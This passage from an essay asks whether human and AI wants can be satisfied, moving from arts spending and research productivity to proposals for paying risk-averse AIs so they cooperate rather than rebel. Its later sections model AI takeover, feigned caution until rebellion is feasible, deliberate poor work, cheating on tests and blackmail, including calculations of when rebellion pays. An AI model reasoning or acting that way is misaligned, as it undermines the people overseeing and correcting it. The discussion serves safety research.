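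Live performance does not have this advantage, since a string quartet still takes four players forty minutes to perform, as it did in Mozart's time. Because the players' pay has to keep up with everyone else's, concerts get more expensive relative to goods that machines help to make. But each concert takes no more labour than before, so rising spending on concerts does not show that listeners are using more labour or materials.

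The limit on time applies to each mind separately, so someone could avoid it by having more minds. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss wants like this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with advanced AI would bring about a very good future. They see nothing incoherent in preferring 2,000 blissful copies of oneself twice as much as 1,000. If the reader made a thousand copies of herself, together they could read five million books, using roughly a thousand times the resources. But they would also eat a thousand times as much food (or use a thousand times as much electricity, if they were software), so copying does not support any contrast between reading and eating. The original reader also might not gain anything unless she could share the copies' memories.

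### What richer people spend on the arts

If aesthetic interests need ever more resources, people should spend a growing share of their income on the arts as they get richer. Economists call such a good a luxury, meaning that its income elasticity is above 1. The evidence that the arts are a luxury is mixed. In *Demand*, a handbook chapter on arts spending, Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette report that many estimates of income elasticity for live performances are below 1, and that some are not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Major Influences on the Demand for Opera Tickets*, a study of twenty opera companies, found that income had no significant effect on subscribers' attendance.

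Createquity's *Attendance and Public Participation in the Performing Arts* (2015) summarises a review of 44 statistical studies published since 1966, of which 29 estimated how demand responds to price or income. It concludes that the data have not confirmed the view of the arts as a luxury. In support, it reports that 12 of the 29 studies found that demand responds relatively little to price, while four found a strong response. These counts do not show how demand responds to income.

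One explanation for the low income elasticities is that going to the theatre takes time as well as money. A lawyer who could earn $500 in an evening gives up more by going than a shop assistant does. Higher pay therefore makes people more able to afford the ticket but less willing to spare the evening. Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette report that Glenn Withers tried to separate the two effects in 1980 and found an income elasticity of about 1. Marta Zieba did something similar in 2009 with 40 years of data from 178 German public theatres, and found an elasticity of about 1 for disposable income but well above 1 for "full income", which adds the value of leisure time. Seaman (2006), in *Empirical Studies of Demand for the Performing Arts*, concludes that only the rare studies that account for the value of time confirm that the arts are luxuries. He also finds that education predicts attendance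 better than income does.

The higher estimates may be more relevant to a future in which people are rich without working, because an evening out would cost them no wages. But even an elasticity of 1 can't hold for long as income rises. At that elasticity, someone who goes to four performances a year would go to 4,000, or 11 a day, if her income rose a thousandfold. The same limit applies to Fogel's elasticity above 1 for leisure. Once her evenings are full, she can spend more only by making each one more lavish.

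She may also learn to get more out of each performance. Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette describe a model in which

appreciation = taste × number of performances,

and taste grows with experience. If a listener's taste doubles, she can get the same appreciation from half as many concerts. She might go more often instead, since each concert is now worth more to her, and the model allows for either. So an interest in music can deepen for decades while the listener's spending on it falls.

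### Whether discoveries keep getting more expensive

Science provides better examples for premise 3. Ernest Lawrence's first cyclotron, a particle accelerator he built around 1930, was small enough to hold in one hand. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva is 27 kilometres around, and physicists have proposed a successor of about 91 kilometres. They can't learn what happens at higher energies by reanalysing old results, so satisfying their curiosity takes more steel, land and electricity.

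Telescopes are similar, although the returns on size are better. Light from a star spreads out as it travels, so seeing an equally bright star ten times as far away takes a mirror ten times as wide, with a hundred times the area. But the volume of space within that distance is a thousand times as large. Ignoring dust and the expansion of the universe, larger telescopes therefore reveal more stars of a familiar kind per square metre of mirror, at least until the engineering becomes too difficult. Everyone can also share the pictures. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, or a little over a dollar for each person alive.

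The best-known evidence that discovery gets harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip, which the industry has done about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They use a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

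If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing spending on research by the pay of highly educated workers. In the working paper that preceded the article, they estimate that research effort in the whole American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and that its productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 (Bloom et al., 2017). At that rate productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. They also found declines for most of the crops and medical treatments they examined. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work alongside other evidence that technological improvements take more and more research.

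The measure matters because Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement. They remark that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Between 1971 and 2014, about 21 doublings made chips roughly three million times as dense. By the end of that period, a research workforce 18 times as large was therefore adding about three million times as many transistors per chip every two years, or some 165,000 times as many per researcher, so ideas had become much easier to find if counted by transistors added.

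Bloom and colleagues also mention a family of models that broadly fits their results, in which

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S.

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. They estimate that β is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. If S stays fixed, progress never stops, but each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. For chips, that is only 15% longer, so if the first doubling took two years, the twenty-first would take 32 years. For the economy, it is nearly 11 times as long, so if one doubling took 50 years, the next would take about 530.

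Premise 3 is therefore true of people who want knowledge to keep growing by a constant percentage, but not of someone like the number theorist, who wants another theorem worth understanding even if it enlarges mathematics by a smaller fraction than the last one did.

Some economists dispute this finding. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed patenting by American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* puts the rise at 50% since 1977, though it says the data vary too much to be sure that the ratio rose at all. It also reports that "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, have tripled per dollar of research. On this view, researchers are as inventive as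 ever, but markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth.

Patents measure ideas more directly than growth does, but they measure understanding poorly. Nobody can patent a theorem or the age of a galaxy, and firms may apply for patents to keep competitors away. Neither side of this dispute has measured what a curious person cares about.

Other replies accept that particular fields get harder. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) propose a model in which firms run out of ways to improve their technology and close, and new firms take over with technologies that still have room for improvement. That would let growth continue even though every technology eventually stalls. Bloom and colleagues had considered a similar possibility, and replied that research productivity has also fallen for the economy as a whole, where new technologies should already have made up for old ones.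 *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find* makes the simpler point that people also get better at finding ideas. (AI systems that do research could be a large example of this. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that they would help much less if the real constraint lies outside the laboratory.)

### New kinds of goods

Even if every existing want has a limit, people may keep inventing things to want. In a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that more horses make people better off, but only up to a ceiling. Yet a middle-class person today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. Trammell concludes that the ceiling must have risen as people invented new goods.

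Trammell argues that if owning a vast number of horses would feel like being Genghis Khan, the pleasure would come from having more than other people. To exclude that pleasure, he compares a middle-class person today with one in a society where everyone has a million horses.

In his model, each good has its own ceiling, and total value is the sum over all the goods that exist. A simple version makes each good worth 1 − 1/c, where c is the amount a person consumes (and worth nothing if c is below 1). If there are N goods at the same price and she spreads a budget of C evenly over them, her total is

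value = N × (1 − N/C).

With 10 goods and 100 units to spend, she gets 9 out of a possible 10. Ten times the money raises this only to 9.9, but if the number of goods also grows tenfold, it rises to 90. One more unit is then worth exactly as much to her as it was at the start. So new goods can keep additional resources valuable indefinitely, even though she can nearly satisfy each want.

New goods also help people who don't get any richer. With 20 goods instead of 10, a budget of 100 gives her 16 instead of 9. So inventing something to enjoy can substitute for having more resources, although in this version a budget of 100 can't provide more than 25, however many goods there are.

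A new product raises the ceiling only if no quantity of older goods could replace it. Trammell's example of one that doesn't is a loaf twice the usual size, since anyone could already have bought two loaves. He does not claim to know how common products that do are. His indirect evidence is that people seem very averse to risk when they invest but still save a lot for a future in which they expect to be richer. This makes sense if they expect better things to buy. But, as he acknowledges, it also makes sense if they expect to develop expensive habits or need more money to keep up with their neighbours.

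Wealth may itself lead firms to create new products. According to *Unequal gains from product innovations* (2017), firms in the United States responded to growing demand from high-income households by introducing more products for them, and the resulting competition held down prices. Annual inflation was 0.65 percentage points lower for households earning more than $100,000 a year than for those earning less than $30,000. Many of those products were probably closer to variations on existing goods than to something as new as the smartphone, but the study gives some reason to doubt that very rich people would run out of things to buy.

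### One unsatisfied preference

Premise 4 moves from particular values to human values as a whole. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similar step in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*. In their example, a diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but she stops caring about oxygen once she has enough. She would still take an easy opportunity to make the world much better, and then another. Her preferences as a whole are therefore insatiable, even though her preference for oxygen is satiable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same would be true of an AI system with many complicated preferences. Even if only one preference were unsatisfied, the system would prefer to put all the remaining resources towards it.

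Yudkowsky and Soares add two variants that don't require an insatiable goal. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could still use more resources to make sure that the car was red, because it would never be completely certain. It could also build defences in case someone tried to paint the car blue, which is the same reasoning as Hobbes's argument about security.

If total value is the sum of several terms and one of them always rises with resources, the total always rises too. But this applies only if one term is insatiable in resources, and the number theorist's interest is not. It also matters whether the agent has any preference against taking more. A person who wants to improve the world and also hates stealing may leave her neighbour's savings alone, even though she could do some good with them.

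In the red-car variant, the AI always wants more resources but soon has very little to gain from them. Suppose the chance that it is wrong about the car starts at 1%, and each unit of resources halves it. After 20 units the chance is about one in 100 million. The AI would still want a twenty-first unit, but that unit could improve its chance of success by only about one in 200 million. So the AI is insatiable only in the weak sense that economists assume of consumers.

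### Where great wealth would go

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how people would spend their money if advanced AI made them millions or billions of times richer. People's self-interested wants usually satiate quickly, while their wish to do good satiates slowly or not at all. A poor person therefore spends mostly on herself. As she gets richer, each extra dollar she spends on herself matters less to her, until a dollar spent on doing good matters more. From then on, most of her additional money goes to doing good, even if she cares about it only slightly.

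Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a good argument that most resources would go to whichever preferences satiate slowest, but they doubt that those preferences would be altruistic. A person might want to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps, build more and more shrines to herself, or have larger works of art than a rival. Any of these desires could absorb resources as readily as charity does. People could also care about an ideology that has little to do with what is good.

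Billionaires together own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that wealth would produce $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6% of that return. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as a weak sign that much greater wealth would not make people much more generous, especially if technology gives them better ways to spend it on themselves.

The figure is little evidence of whether the billionaires' own wants are satiable, because they can hardly be consuming the other $750 billion. There are about 3,000 of them, so each would have to spend $250 million a year. Presumably they reinvest most of it. Some may intend to give it away later, and others may want to keep control of their companies or stay ahead of other billionaires. The last two motives could be insatiable, but they have little to do with enjoying more goods.

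Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects people to use AI systems mainly to increase their own consumption. He observes that people today are many times richer than their ancestors but still spend nearly everything on themselves, their families and their friends. Gifts and charity make up about 3% of a typical American household's spending. He thinks it is very unclear whether selfish wants can be satisfied.

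Trammell's work supports Barnett on this point. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) reprints the abstract of a paper in which Trammell argues that standard models exaggerate how far growth will shift spending away from consumption, because they leave out new products. If the range of things worth buying grows as fast as people's incomes, the shift that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe may never come. But low giving today does not settle whether it will, since people may not yet be rich enough for the shift to begin.

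### Nearly all of the spending and little of the value

A small model shows what happens when one faint open-ended value competes with a satiable one. An agent divides its budget between x, spent on a satiable good, and y, spent on an open-ended one:

value = (1 − e^(−x)) + 0.001 × ln(1 + y).

The first term approaches a limit but never reaches it, and the second grows logarithmically with a weight of only 0.001. An agent with less than about 6.9 units of resources does best by spending everything on x. With more, it does best when the last unit spent on each good adds the same utility, which happens when e^(−x) = 0.001/(1 + y).

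The last column of the table gives the highest risk of total loss that the agent would accept for a chance at a million units.

| Budget | Spent on x | Spent on y | Share spent on y | Value | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.632 | 38% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% | 1.0008 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 986.2 | 98.6% | 1.0069 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.7 | 999,979.3 | 99.998% | 1.0138 | none |

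With a million units, the agent spends 99.998% of its budget on the open-ended good, as the abundance argument predicts, but that spending provides only 1.4% of its value. With 10 units, it has nearly everything it cares about, so it would accept only about a 1.3% chance of ruin to become a hundred thousand times richer. Because the logarithm grows without limit, a large enough prize would persuade it to accept a 50% chance of ruin, but that prize would have to be about 10^435 units. An agent with 1 unit would accept much more risk because it still lacks most of the satiable good.

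The result depends on the weight and shape of the open-ended term. Changing either hardly affects how a rich agent spends its budget, but it makes a huge difference to the risk that an agent with 10 units would take:

| Open-ended term | Share spent on y with 1,000,000 units | Highest acceptable risk with 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 × ln(1 + y) | 99.998% | 1.3% |
| ln(1 + y) | 99.999% | 79% |
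| 0.001 × y | 99.999% | 99.9% |

Therefore, even if a rich person spends almost everything on art, charity or galaxies, we can't infer how much she would risk to get more. If she values them linearly, she is willing to gamble nearly everything, even if she gives them only a tiny weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a related concern about trade between people with different moral views. These people may be easy to satisfy while they are poor, but not once they are rich and only their linear wants remain.

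Adding Trammell's new goods reverses the spending pattern. Suppose there are 100,000 different satiable goods, each as valuable as the first, and the agent has a million units. It spends almost 10 units on each satiable good and only about 21 on the open-ended one, or 0.002% of its budget. If it had only 10 units and the same goods were available, it would accept a 99.99% risk of losing everything for a chance at the million. This is an extreme case, because new goods are unlikely to stay as valuable as the first ones. Still, it shows that a long list of limited wants, like Marshall's, can increase an agent's desire for resources far more than one weak open-ended interest does.

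## Building AI systems with limited wants

Employers rarely need staff who share their deepest values, because most people will do useful work for a salary and would not risk prison for a fortune. Some AI researchers hope for a similar arrangement with AI systems. Designers could try to build AIs whose own wants take few resources to satisfy, whether or not human values are satiable. Such an AI would have little to gain from seizing more resources, even if its designers had failed to give it the goals they intended.

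### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. An AI could satisfice by aiming to make at least 100 paperclips, but turning the whole Earth into paperclips would also meet that goal. If the AI instead maximises its chance of having made at least 100, it has a reason to keep counting and guarding them.

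Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which she proposed in the mid-2010s, make most kinds of extreme plan unlikely. A quantilizer considers the actions that, say, a person might take in its place, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 1%. Suppose a person would do something disastrous once in a million times. Even if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%, an AI that picks from that 1% will choose one at most 100 times as often, or once in 10,000. The drawback is that the AI can't do much that a person would almost never do. Quantilizers also limit only how hard an AI searches for good plans, not the goal itself.

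### A wage instead of the universe

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose limiting what AIs want. They are concerned about misaligned AIs, which have goals their developers did not intend. Such an AI may have little to lose by rebelling, because its developers will probably retrain it or shut it down if it pursues its goal openly. They suggest paying AIs and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to safety checks. A failed rebellion would then cost an AI its future pay.

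An AI with linear values won't cooperate in exchange for any share of resources that people could realistically give it. If it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it will cooperate only for more than half the universe, even if it fully trusts the offer. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, they must offer it 98% of the universe.

Thornley and MacAskill therefore want developers to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources. Their main example is an AI that values wealth according to

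u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. This is the bounded but never full curve again, so no amount of wealth can give the AI more than 1.

Suppose again that rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Since the whole universe is worth at most 1, rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it has a 51% chance of receiving x dollars and otherwise gets nothing. It prefers to cooperate if

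0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

Dividing both sides by 0.51 and rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln(51), or about $393.18. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. That sum gives the AI 98% of the greatest possible value, so it values one extra percentage point of probability more than the rest of the universe.

In general, if the AI expects to receive its pay with probability p and to succeed in a rebellion with probability q, the smallest sufficient payment is

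x = (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)),

where α, the number 0.01 in the example, measures how risk-averse the AI is.

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment if α = 0.01 | Payment if α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | $70 | $703,000 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 99% | 90% | $240 | $2.4 million |
| 99% | 98.9% | $690 | $6.9 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

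(For the second row, Thornley and MacAskill give $3.94 million in the last column, apparently because they round $393.18 up to $394 before multiplying by 10,000.)

These sums are the present value of all future pay, so the daily payments are much smaller. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, it would value $394 the same as about 10 cents a day, and $3.94 million the same as about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a day of work by a superintelligent AI would be worth much more than $1,000. They recommend paying far more than the minimum, partly in case developers have misjudged the AI and partly because AIs may deserve fair treatment. They would also pay each running copy separately, since a copy may not care what the others receive. Paying a million copies 10 cents a day each would cost $100,000 a day.

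Small payments could also discourage an AI from deliberately doing poor work. Suppose that solving a safety problem would cut an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI with linear values would need almost 2% of the universe to make solving the problem worthwhile, but the AI with α = 0.01 would do it for about $2.

An AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it could either steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With risk aversion α = 0.01, it cooperates, because $10 gives it less than a tenth of the value it could have. With α = 1, it steals, because $10 already gives it almost all of that value.

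### Why the shape of the curve matters

A ceiling on value makes little difference to many choices, but it is essential when paying an AI to cooperate. Suppose an AI valued wealth as ln(1+w) and believed that a successful rebellion was worth 10^50 dollars. If it had a 51% chance of being paid for cooperating and a 50% chance of succeeding if it rebelled, it would demand about 10^49 dollars to cooperate. Nobody could pay that much, even though the AI would value each extra dollar far less as its wealth grew.

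Any bounded curve would solve this problem. Thornley and MacAskill prefer this one, constant absolute risk aversion, because an AI with it does not take bigger risks as it gets richer. The curve's shortfall from its ceiling is e^(−0.01w). Adding $1,000 to every possible outcome of a choice divides every shortfall by the same factor, about 22,000, so the AI would make the same choice with $1,000 in the bank as with nothing. The AI is also easier to train, because its trainers can tell which gamble it should choose without knowing how much it thinks it owns.

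The same arithmetic protects against a well-known argument for taking risks. Many people would refuse one coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, but would accept a hundred of them, because they would almost certainly come out ahead. Copies of an AI might reason this way and all agree to gamble. With α = 0.01, however, each toss multiplies the AI's expected shortfall by about 1.43. A hundred tosses are far worse for it than one, and so are a hundred copies each taking one toss.

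Thornley and MacAskill admit that it seems unwise to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, but they argue that the preference is consistent, so nobody could exploit the AI by leading it through trades that left it worse off. They conclude that a clever AI would have no obvious reason to abandon the preference. This is plausible for an AI that follows the curve exactly. But training will probably produce something messier, and an AI with several conflicting drives could resolve the conflict in favour of one that has no upper limit.

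### How developers might train it

Developers could start by describing this kind of caution in the documents they already use to shape an AI's character, or by training it on written examples of cautious choices. They could also offer it real gambles during training, such as $4 for certain or a coin toss for $10, and let it spend what it wins.

Thornley and MacAskill insist on using real resources because an AI could be cautious about an imaginary score and still value paperclips linearly. Money is different because an AI can exchange it for nearly anything. If an AI cares only about paperclips, values them linearly, and knows that each dollar always buys the same number, it has to value dollars linearly too. Training it to be cautious with dollars should therefore change how it values paperclips, unless the training makes it irrational or mistaken about prices. They conjecture that a change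 in its values is the most likely result.

Their most ambitious method adds payments to reinforcement learning, in which trainers give an AI's behaviour a numerical reward and adjust the AI towards behaviour that scores higher. The developers would choose the payments so that each unit of reward adds the same amount to u. If each unit adds 0.1, an AI that earns 5 units in total receives $69, and one that earns 9 receives $230.

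Suppose one plan is sure to earn 5 units of reward and another has equal chances of earning 9 or nothing. The second plan pays more dollars on average ($115), so an AI that valued dollars linearly would choose it. But it earns only 4.5 units of reward on average, so training would push the AI towards the first plan, which an AI with the intended curve would choose anyway. The same training could therefore make an AI both capable and cautious. However, it guarantees only that the two incentives agree, and an AI might learn to pursue reward without caring about the money.

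A misaligned AI that understood its situation could also pretend to be cautious until it had a good chance to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill think this is less likely than an AI pretending to share its developers' goals, because caution is simpler and may take hold before the AI is capable of pretending. They cite an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to make risk-averse choices with a single pass through 32 examples. Caution is also compatible with many goals, so developers could fail to give an AI the right goal and still be safe from it.

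### Whether caution learned on small gambles lasts

Developers can't offer an AI enormous resources during training, so they have to hope that its caution about small sums will carry over to very large ones. Kristina Zhang, Thornley and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on choices between gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. They told the model to treat these sums as representing real resources, because models otherwise responded that such amounts of money make no sense. In each of the largest gambles, one option stood for cooperating with people and the other for rebelling.

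| Method | Share of cooperative choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | about 2% |
| Training on examples of good answers | 70% |
| "Tie training" | 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The researchers found similar results with larger and smaller versions of Qwen3 and with models from Google and Meta. The training did not significantly reduce performance on a test of general knowledge, and some of the caution carried over to gambles with computing time, lives saved and a user's money. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to judge answers, which is easier than producing them. It rated cautious reasoning above reckless or overly timid reasoning 99.6% of the time.

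It is encouraging that such simple training had any effect so far from the training examples. But an AI that chose to rebel 30% of the time, with each choice independent, would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. The researchers say this is not reliable enough to protect against misalignment. The tests also used written questions about imaginary prizes, and a model that answers them cautiously might behave differently with real power. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which cites these tests, continues work on the training problem.

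Training with small prizes also reduces the margin for error. An AI with α = 0.000001 would be safe for about $4 million, but it is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a coin toss for $2,001. With prizes below $100, its choices would be almost the same as those of an AI that wanted the whole universe. So trainers who can afford only small gambles have to aim for much more caution than is needed to prevent a rebellion.

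### Near-certain success and fear of catastrophe

The last row of the payment table shows that no offer will persuade an AI to cooperate once it is so powerful that it is more confident of winning a rebellion than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and hope to make deals with weaker AIs first. Those AIs may suspect that any chance to rebel is a test, and people could pay them to reveal their true goals and to help make later AIs safe. The proposal therefore gives people and AIs more time, and its success depends on how they use that time.

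Another problem is that the curve is bounded above but not below. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, so that w is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. An unlimited supply of blue paperclips is worth 1 to it, but 2,000 red ones are worth about −485 million. It would therefore give up a near-certainty of endless blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones.

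If the AI cared about human welfare in the same way, a tiny risk of a hellish future might lead it to refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do enormous good. It could even try to drive humanity extinct to rule that future out. Thornley and MacAskill therefore warn companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. They think it fits better with an AI that follows instructions within fixed limits. For such an AI, a catastrophe would be disobeying in some terrible way.

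Payment can reduce the problem if the AI could use its pay to soften a catastrophe. If it is 90% sure it could do this, it will follow instructions that make the catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. But if an instruction raises the risk from one in a billion to more than one in a million, the AI will follow it only if it is more than 99.9% sure.

The same reasoning is supposed to keep the AI from taking over even when doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. In another example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the AI cooperates and 10% if it rebels, but cooperating brings a 51% chance of payment. The chance of a catastrophe without payment is therefore 9.8% if the AI cooperates, slightly below the 10% if it rebels, so it cooperates. This works because each dollar of pay can make up for one red paperclip. It would not work if the catastrophe also destroyed the AI's savings.

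### Whether caution would crowd out better motives

Critics of the proposal object that caution about resources conflicts with motives we would want an AI to have. An AI that wanted to cure diseases, or to help countries agree to slow down AI development, would sometimes need to take risks to get resources. An AI that cared about nothing beyond the first few hundred dollars could hardly run a company worth trillions well. The critics also worry about work that people can't easily check, because an AI that works only for pay has no reason to do such work better than its employers can measure.

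Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be cautious only with its own money. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their bonuses encourage them to take sensible risks with the fund's. For research that nobody can judge yet, people could promise the AI a bonus, to be paid once they can judge it. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay after five years, a bonus of about $633 would be enough.

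The reply about traders explains how a cautious AI could do bold work for other people, but it is less convincing about the AI's own good motives. If training an AI to be cautious with money caps how much it values paperclips, the same training should cap how much another AI values curing diseases. That AI would care very little about cures beyond those its first few hundred dollars could buy. Supporters suggest telling the AI during training to choose cautiously, so that an obedient AI would learn only to follow instructions. But this training might also teach a disobedient AI only how to answer when someone is watching.

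The missing floor might also make the AI easy to blackmail, since a threat to create red paperclips could outweigh any salary. Supporters think developers would usually have the advantage over a blackmailer because developers can see what the AI does and have a record of keeping promises.

Other critics think reckless AIs could be useful, because a weak AI that tried to take over and failed would be much more striking evidence of danger than one that quietly accepted a payment. This is probably true, but an AI willing to try despite a small chance of success might succeed.

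### Satisfying the wants an AI already has

Alex Mallen makes a more modest proposal in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). He suggests that developers find out which of an AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, then satisfy those wants instead of trying to change them, as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously. Mallen compares these wants to hunger, which good people feel too, though almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat.

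His main example is an AI that wants a high score for its work. Developers could give it the highest score and even use that score to update a copy of the model that they never deploy. Developers would give up almost nothing by doing this, and it would satisfy an AI that cared only about the score, but not one that wanted to influence the version doing important work. Giving that second AI what it wanted could be dangerous.

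To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed outcome and, for example, a 99% chance of whatever it wants most that takes few resources to provide. If the AI is indifferent, it values the guaranteed outcome about 99% as much as that thing. If it also has no other unintended wants and is 90% confident that developers will keep their side of the deal, it should rebel only if it thinks it has more than an 89% chance of success.

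Mallen argues that this could also improve the AI's work. An AI that is anxious to score well may cheat on tests or hide its mistakes. Once it is sure of a good score, any real wish to help would have more influence on what it does. It might also put less effort into its work, but he thinks developers could measure this effect and might be able to correct it with a little extra training.

The main risk is that meeting an AI's easily satisfied wants could leave more ambitious ones to determine its behaviour. Mallen observes that meeting the basic needs of people who oppose their government can make it less stable, because they then have more time to organise a rebellion. If 90% of an AI's motivation is a wish for good scores and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the first could leave it acting almost entirely on the second, although it would still be afraid of losing its scores. Maslow's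 deficiency needs similarly stop motivating people once they are met.

Before satisfying the wants that are easy to satisfy, developers would need to be fairly sure that the AI has no dangerous ones, which is much harder than discovering that it likes high scores. The plan could also fail if the AI did not trust its developers or was very confident that it could take over. Mallen does not expect the approach to control AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. He thinks it is most useful for AIs that mostly want to help, can't yet take over, and are doing safety research that people struggle to check.

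Developers may also find it hard to learn what an AI wants. When Mallen described the plan to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and offered it choices of this kind, it generally denied having preferences, though in one trial it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. This is very weak evidence, because an AI that was ashamed of such wants could also deny having them.

### Making sure and standing guard

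Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that satiable wants would make a superintelligent AI safe. If even one of its preferences remained unsatisfied, the AI could use everything left over to pursue it. The AI in their red car example also had reasons to gather resources, so that it could be surer of the car's colour and defend the car. The online material for If Anyone Builds It adds that an AI that wanted to protect something forever might build defences against aliens who could arrive in millions of years.

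These motives are weak when acting on them is risky. An AI that is 99.99% sure its car will stay red can raise that probability by at most 0.01 percentage points by taking over the world. It should refuse if a takeover has more than about a one in 10,000 chance of failing and losing it the car. But if the AI can take the extra resources at no risk, even a tiny gain is a reason to take them.

An AI might also want to guard against people, because they are unpredictable. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that dislikes uncertainty about the future number of paperclips and could remove that uncertainty by taking control. In an example where a successful rebellion would produce 1,000 paperclips, they calculate that this dislike raises the payment needed to deter rebellion only from 392.95 paperclips' worth of resources to 393.18, however large the uncertainty. They again assume that the AI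 thinks people are more likely to pay it than its rebellion is to succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could satisfy its wants completely and still destroy humanity in the process. It might need a whole solar system, or fear that people would build a rival AI. Even an AI with no hostility toward people would start on Earth, and using up this planet might be the easiest way to reach others. They compare this to people's treatment of chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees and few wish them harm, but chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood.

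A defender of limited wants could reply that it would take very little kindness to save us. Suppose an AI values having x planets at 1 − e^(−x). Once it has 50, another would add only about 10^(−22) to that value, so the AI would leave Earth alone if it cared about people even a trillionth as much as about its main goal. Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making AI with a weak interest in pleasing others relies on a similar effect.

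But the AI starts with no planets, and the first one would be worth 0.63 to it. Its faint kindness would save Earth only if it could get its first few planets elsewhere without much delay or risk. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would treat people well even if it wanted to keep them around. Limited wants also give more influence to any faint motive, including a dislike of people or a wish to experiment on them.

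## Representing open-ended human values in AI

An AI that works for a modest salary still needs some picture of what its employers value. A rough picture is enough for most jobs, because people can say what they want and correct the result. An AI that helps a whole society decide how to use its resources needs a much more accurate one, because it will often have to act in situations nobody has thought about.

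Designers might give an AI a fixed list of needs and have it stop once it has met them. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom observes that nearly every culture has imagined a land of plenty, such as the medieval Land of Cockayne, with continual feasting and unlimited rest. An AI that took its list from a hungry medieval peasant would have provided feasts and rest, then stopped. Many people today have plenty of food and free time, but few of them think they live in utopia.

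The opposite mistake is to maximise one open-ended value at the expense of everything else, although an open-ended value need not crowd out the others. As in the earlier spending model, an AI with ample resources that valued both knowledge and people's comfort could spend almost everything on knowledge and still provide nearly all the comfort people could use. Comfort would suffer badly only if the AI's goal left it out. Two linear values are harder to combine. If a unit of resources spent on knowledge is worth 1 and a unit spent on beauty is worth 0.99, the AI will spend nothing on beauty.

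### Wants that scarcity hides

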